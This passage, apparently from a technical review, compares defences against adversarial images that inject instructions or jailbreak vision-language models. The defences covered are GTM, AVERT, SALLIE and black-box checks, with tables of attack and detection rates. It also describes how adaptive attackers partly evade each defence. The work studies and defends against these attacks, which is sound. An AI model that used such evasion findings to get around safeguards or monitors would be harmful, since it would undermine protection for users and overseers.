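| A | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | (2, 1.5) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| D | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |

If GTM can zero only one token, it zeroes C. Token D changes $h_1$ as much as C does, but it rotates the vector without changing the vector's length, so D's score is zero.

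Whether C is the right choice depends on which changes in $h_1$ make the attacker's reply more likely. In case 1, the reply becomes more likely as $h_1$ moves in the direction it already points, and GTM's ranking is exactly right. In case 2, the reply depends on movement in the direction (0.8, −0.6), so token D matters most, although GTM ranks it last.

### What the ranking theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that ranking tokens by $s_j$ gives the same order as ranking them by the gradient of the attacker's whole reply, apart from errors that shrink as the perturbation gets smaller. Tokens with nearly equal scores may therefore swap places. The proof assumes that the attack succeeds, that the reply's first word is the one the model would almost certainly have chosen anyway, and that the perturbation changes the image tokens only slightly. It also assumes that the model responds smoothly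 to small changes.

Two further assumptions are harder to accept. The first is that the image affects the later words mainly through $h_1$. In a transformer, the image tokens can also affect later words directly. The second is that case 1 holds. Zhang and colleagues assume this alignment, though it is most of what they need to prove for the theorem.

The theorem explains why the score might work, but it doesn't guarantee that GTM will find the right tokens. It also doesn't cover some of the tested attacks, which used large patches or placed no limit on the size of the perturbation. GTM still worked against many of these, so the experiments are better evidence that it works than the proof is.

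### GTM's results

The tests used three open models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Phi-3-Vision-4B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. VMA attacks make an image for one question, while ImgHijack attacks make one that should work with many. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Without a defence | With GTM |
|---|---|---|
| VMA on Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 0% |
| VMA on Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| VMA on LLaVA | 99.6% | 1.3% |
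| ImgHijack, fixed sentence, whole-image perturbation | 100% | 0–5.5% |
| ImgHijack, fixed sentence, stationary patch | 100% | 0% |
| ImgHijack, fixed sentence, moving patch | 9.1–48.2% | 2.7–13.6% |
| ImgHijack, leaking the question, whole-image perturbation | 67.3–100% | 0% |
| Jailbreak through the image alone | 68.2–97.3% | 0–0.9% |
| Jailbreak through image and text | 30.9–99.1% | 10.0–24.6% |

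GTM does not alter the text, and it did worst when the attacker changed the text as well as the image. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/110, which suggests 110 test cases per setting. Zero successes in 110 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

A separate test compared GTM's token score with the first-word score. When the attack changed the first word, both reduced the success rate to 0.9%. When the first word stayed the same, which is the situation GTM's score was designed for, 24.6% of attacks got past it, compared with 30.9% for the first-word score. GTM's score also did better by 5 and 11 percentage points on two published jailbreaks that steer the start of the answer.

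GTM raised the average time per answer only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, and memory use from 15.7 to 17.0 GiB. Its effect on ordinary tasks is larger. In Zhang and colleagues' appendix, Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of varied questions about images, fell from 62.3 to 56.8, although they describe "virtually no performance degradation" in their main results. On a test of tiny objects in very large images, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Both scores fell by about 9% of their original value, so losing 5% of the image tokens did no more damage when the answer depended on a small detail.

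The main experiments assume an attacker who knows the model but ignores GTM. An appendix reports tests of attackers who adapt to GTM. One strategy spread the attack over more tokens, and another optimised the image with GTM's masking already applied. With changes of up to 32 on a scale of 256, the jailbreak succeeded 4.6% of the time with the first strategy and 19.1% with the second, compared with 0.9% for an attacker who ignored GTM. With changes of up to 64, the two strategies succeeded 26.4% and 31.8% of the time.

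The scores can be arranged in the image's layout to make a heatmap for a human reviewer. However, a transformer encoder mixes information between positions, so a token at the top left may carry information from the bottom right. GTM also doesn't detect whether an image was attacked, because it zeroes the highest-scoring 5% of tokens in every image. A reviewer would learn more by comparing the answers with and without masking, and could then look at the zeroed positions if a link appears only in the answer without masking.

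### AVERT checks the answer before it acts

GTM reduces the quality of ordinary answers because it masks every image. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, intervene only when the answer looks suspicious. Their method examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that control what each token takes from the others. It works as follows:

1. Let the model answer as usual.
2. Compare the outputs of every attention head with their usual values on 273 clean images, and find the directions in which they differ most.
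3. Recalculate the probability of the same answer with these directions removed from the image tokens.
4. Recalculate it again with the user's question replaced by unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?"
5. If either check gives a suspicious result, generate a new answer with the directions removed. Otherwise, return the original answer.

The two checks are

$$s_{\mathrm{LC}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \big(\ell_t - \ell_t^{\perp}\big), \qquad s_{\mathrm{QI}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{1}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{4} \big(\ell_t(q'_j) - \ell_t(q)\big)$$

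where $\ell_t$ is the log probability of output token *t*, $\ell_t^{\perp}$ is its value after the removal, $\mathcal{T}$ contains the three tokens that lose the most, *q* is the user's question and the $q'_j$ are the unrelated ones. An injected answer should lose much of its probability when the unusual directions go, and may stay fairly likely whatever the question is.

In one example, an altered image made Qwen2-VL answer with a caption about zebras. The first check gave 5.91, above the threshold of 3.59, which means the three tokens became about 370 times less likely on average. The second gave −1.79, above the threshold of −1.98, which means the opening tokens were still about a sixth as likely after an unrelated question.

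Nguyen and colleagues also ran GTM, using its developers' code. The table averages four kinds of attack and 13 tests of ordinary ability.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With GTM | With AVERT | Ordinary ability kept, GTM | Ordinary ability kept, AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 91.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 90.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 80.3% | 96.2% |
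| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

AVERT's main advantage over GTM on these models is that it does less harm to ordinary answers. The difference was large on pages full of text. On a test of web pages, Qwen2-VL scored 60.7 without a defence, 59.7 with AVERT and 36.8 with GTM. On the newer Qwen3-VL, AVERT also gave better protection, reducing ImgHijack's success rate from 95.2% to 1.7%, while GTM reduced it to 10.8%. But AVERT is slower. It takes 4.25 seconds per input, compared with 2.37 for GTM and 2.00 without a defence.

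AVERT finds its unusual directions without examples of attacks, but its developers used attacks to choose the form of the checks and the number of directions to remove. These attacks resembled two of the four kinds of attack in the final test.

The checks flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers in the development data. If 1 image in 1,000 carried an injection, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. A false alarm does little harm when it only triggers a second answer, but having a person review each one would be a burden.

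AVERT gives a reviewer two answers to compare and two scores that explain the alarm. It doesn't show where in the image the attack is, because it removes the same directions from all the image tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the average change across image tokens stopped 90% of VMA-style attacks and 54% of ImgHijack-style ones. This seems to conflict with GTM's finding that a few tokens carry the attack. Both could be true if a few tokens change so much that they dominate the average, but the published results don't show whether they do.

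The second answer can be wrong even when the injection is gone. In one example, the clean photograph showed a baseball player, and the question was about the breed of the dog. There was no dog, but on the attacked version AVERT's repaired answer named a Dachshund and GTM's named a Dalmatian. As graded by another language model, AVERT recovered a proper answer to the user's question in 64.1% of attacked cases and GTM in 63.2%.

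AVERT assumes that the attacker knows the model but not the defence. In a small extra test with adaptive attackers, images optimised to survive the removal succeeded 22.9% to 25.8% of the time. When the attackers also tried to pass the two checks, most of their attacks failed even without a defence.

### SALLIE detects without locating

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) is a method for detecting an attack before the model writes anything. It runs the model once on the image and question, and takes the hidden state of the last input token at a range of layers. At each layer, it finds the most similar states among about 65,000 stored examples and scores the layer by the share that came from attacks. If four of the five nearest examples were attacks, the score is 0.8. SALLIE averages the scores across layers and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

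The attacks in its image tests used readable text, so the results aren't comparable with those of GTM and AVERT. One set, Astra, consists of written instructions that Azov and colleagues rendered as images. The test had 646 attacks and 460 harmless images.

| Model and calibration | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, all settings tuned | 100% | 10.7% |
| Phi-3.5, only the threshold tuned | 97.5% | 0% |
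| Gemma-4, only the threshold tuned | 96.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-3, all settings tuned | 70.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2, all settings tuned | 28.2% | 0% |

SALLIE failed completely in some cases, which the averages don't show. On Gemma-3, it caught nearly all the attacks in one set of injections but missed all 140 from Astra. Anyone using it would need to calibrate it on the model they use and on images like their own.

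It is also unclear whether a simple alternative, character recognition followed by a text filter, would have worked as well. The text-only detectors in the comparison received the words that accompanied each image but not the words inside it.

Azov and colleagues tested the SALLIE detector on attacks from published collections, none of which were designed to evade it. The results therefore do not show how well it would work against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

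SALLIE gives a reviewer a score but no region to examine. It could also display the stored examples most similar to the suspect input, which might suggest what kind of attack to look for. If the instruction is readable text, the reviewer may then find it by reading the image.

### Without access to the model

GTM needs the model's gradients and must be able to replace its image tokens. AVERT reads and edits values inside the attention heads, and SALLIE reads hidden states. The heatmap methods for CLIP and for written answers need activations. So do methods based on attention, as *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) acknowledges. A company that runs an open model can use all of these methods, but someone who sends images to a closed model through a website can't, because they see only the answers.

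To look for the source of a suspicious answer, someone can cover part of the image, ask the same question again and compare the replies. Covering each square of an 8 by 8 grid in turn takes 64 queries, plus one for the original image. If a malicious link in the original reply disappears only when one particular square is covered, that square probably contributed to it.

This test gives a less clear result than covering a sticker and checking whether "toaster" disappears. Many closed models vary their wording from one run to the next, so the comparison should focus on the suspicious content and include repeated runs of the uncovered image. Covering a square can also remove something the question asks about. A perturbation may still work with any one square covered, because covering a few pixels doesn't have the same effect as zeroing a few image tokens inside the model. More detailed maps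 can require thousands of runs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RISE, which uses random masks, needed 8,001 runs for one CLIP heatmap.

JailGuard automates a related comparison by making eight altered versions of an input and flagging the input if the model's replies differ too much. In Azov and colleagues' test, it missed 61% of the jailbreaks and 44% of the injections in images, and wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless images. It took about 12.9 seconds per input.

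A user can also use one of AVERT's checks, which is to ask an unrelated question while showing the model the same image. If the model answers "What is 17 plus 25?" with the same link, the image is almost certainly causing it. This check won't detect an attack that works only for one particular question.

Cleaning the image first is another option that doesn't need access to the model. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes it with a separate diffusion model. It stopped every injection in Nguyen and colleagues' main tests, but three of the four models kept less than 70% of their normal ability, largely because the cleaning damaged small text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the cleaning changed the total price of two bottles of wine from $249.98 to $233.98. Someone could still use the cleaned image only for comparison and keep the original for reading.
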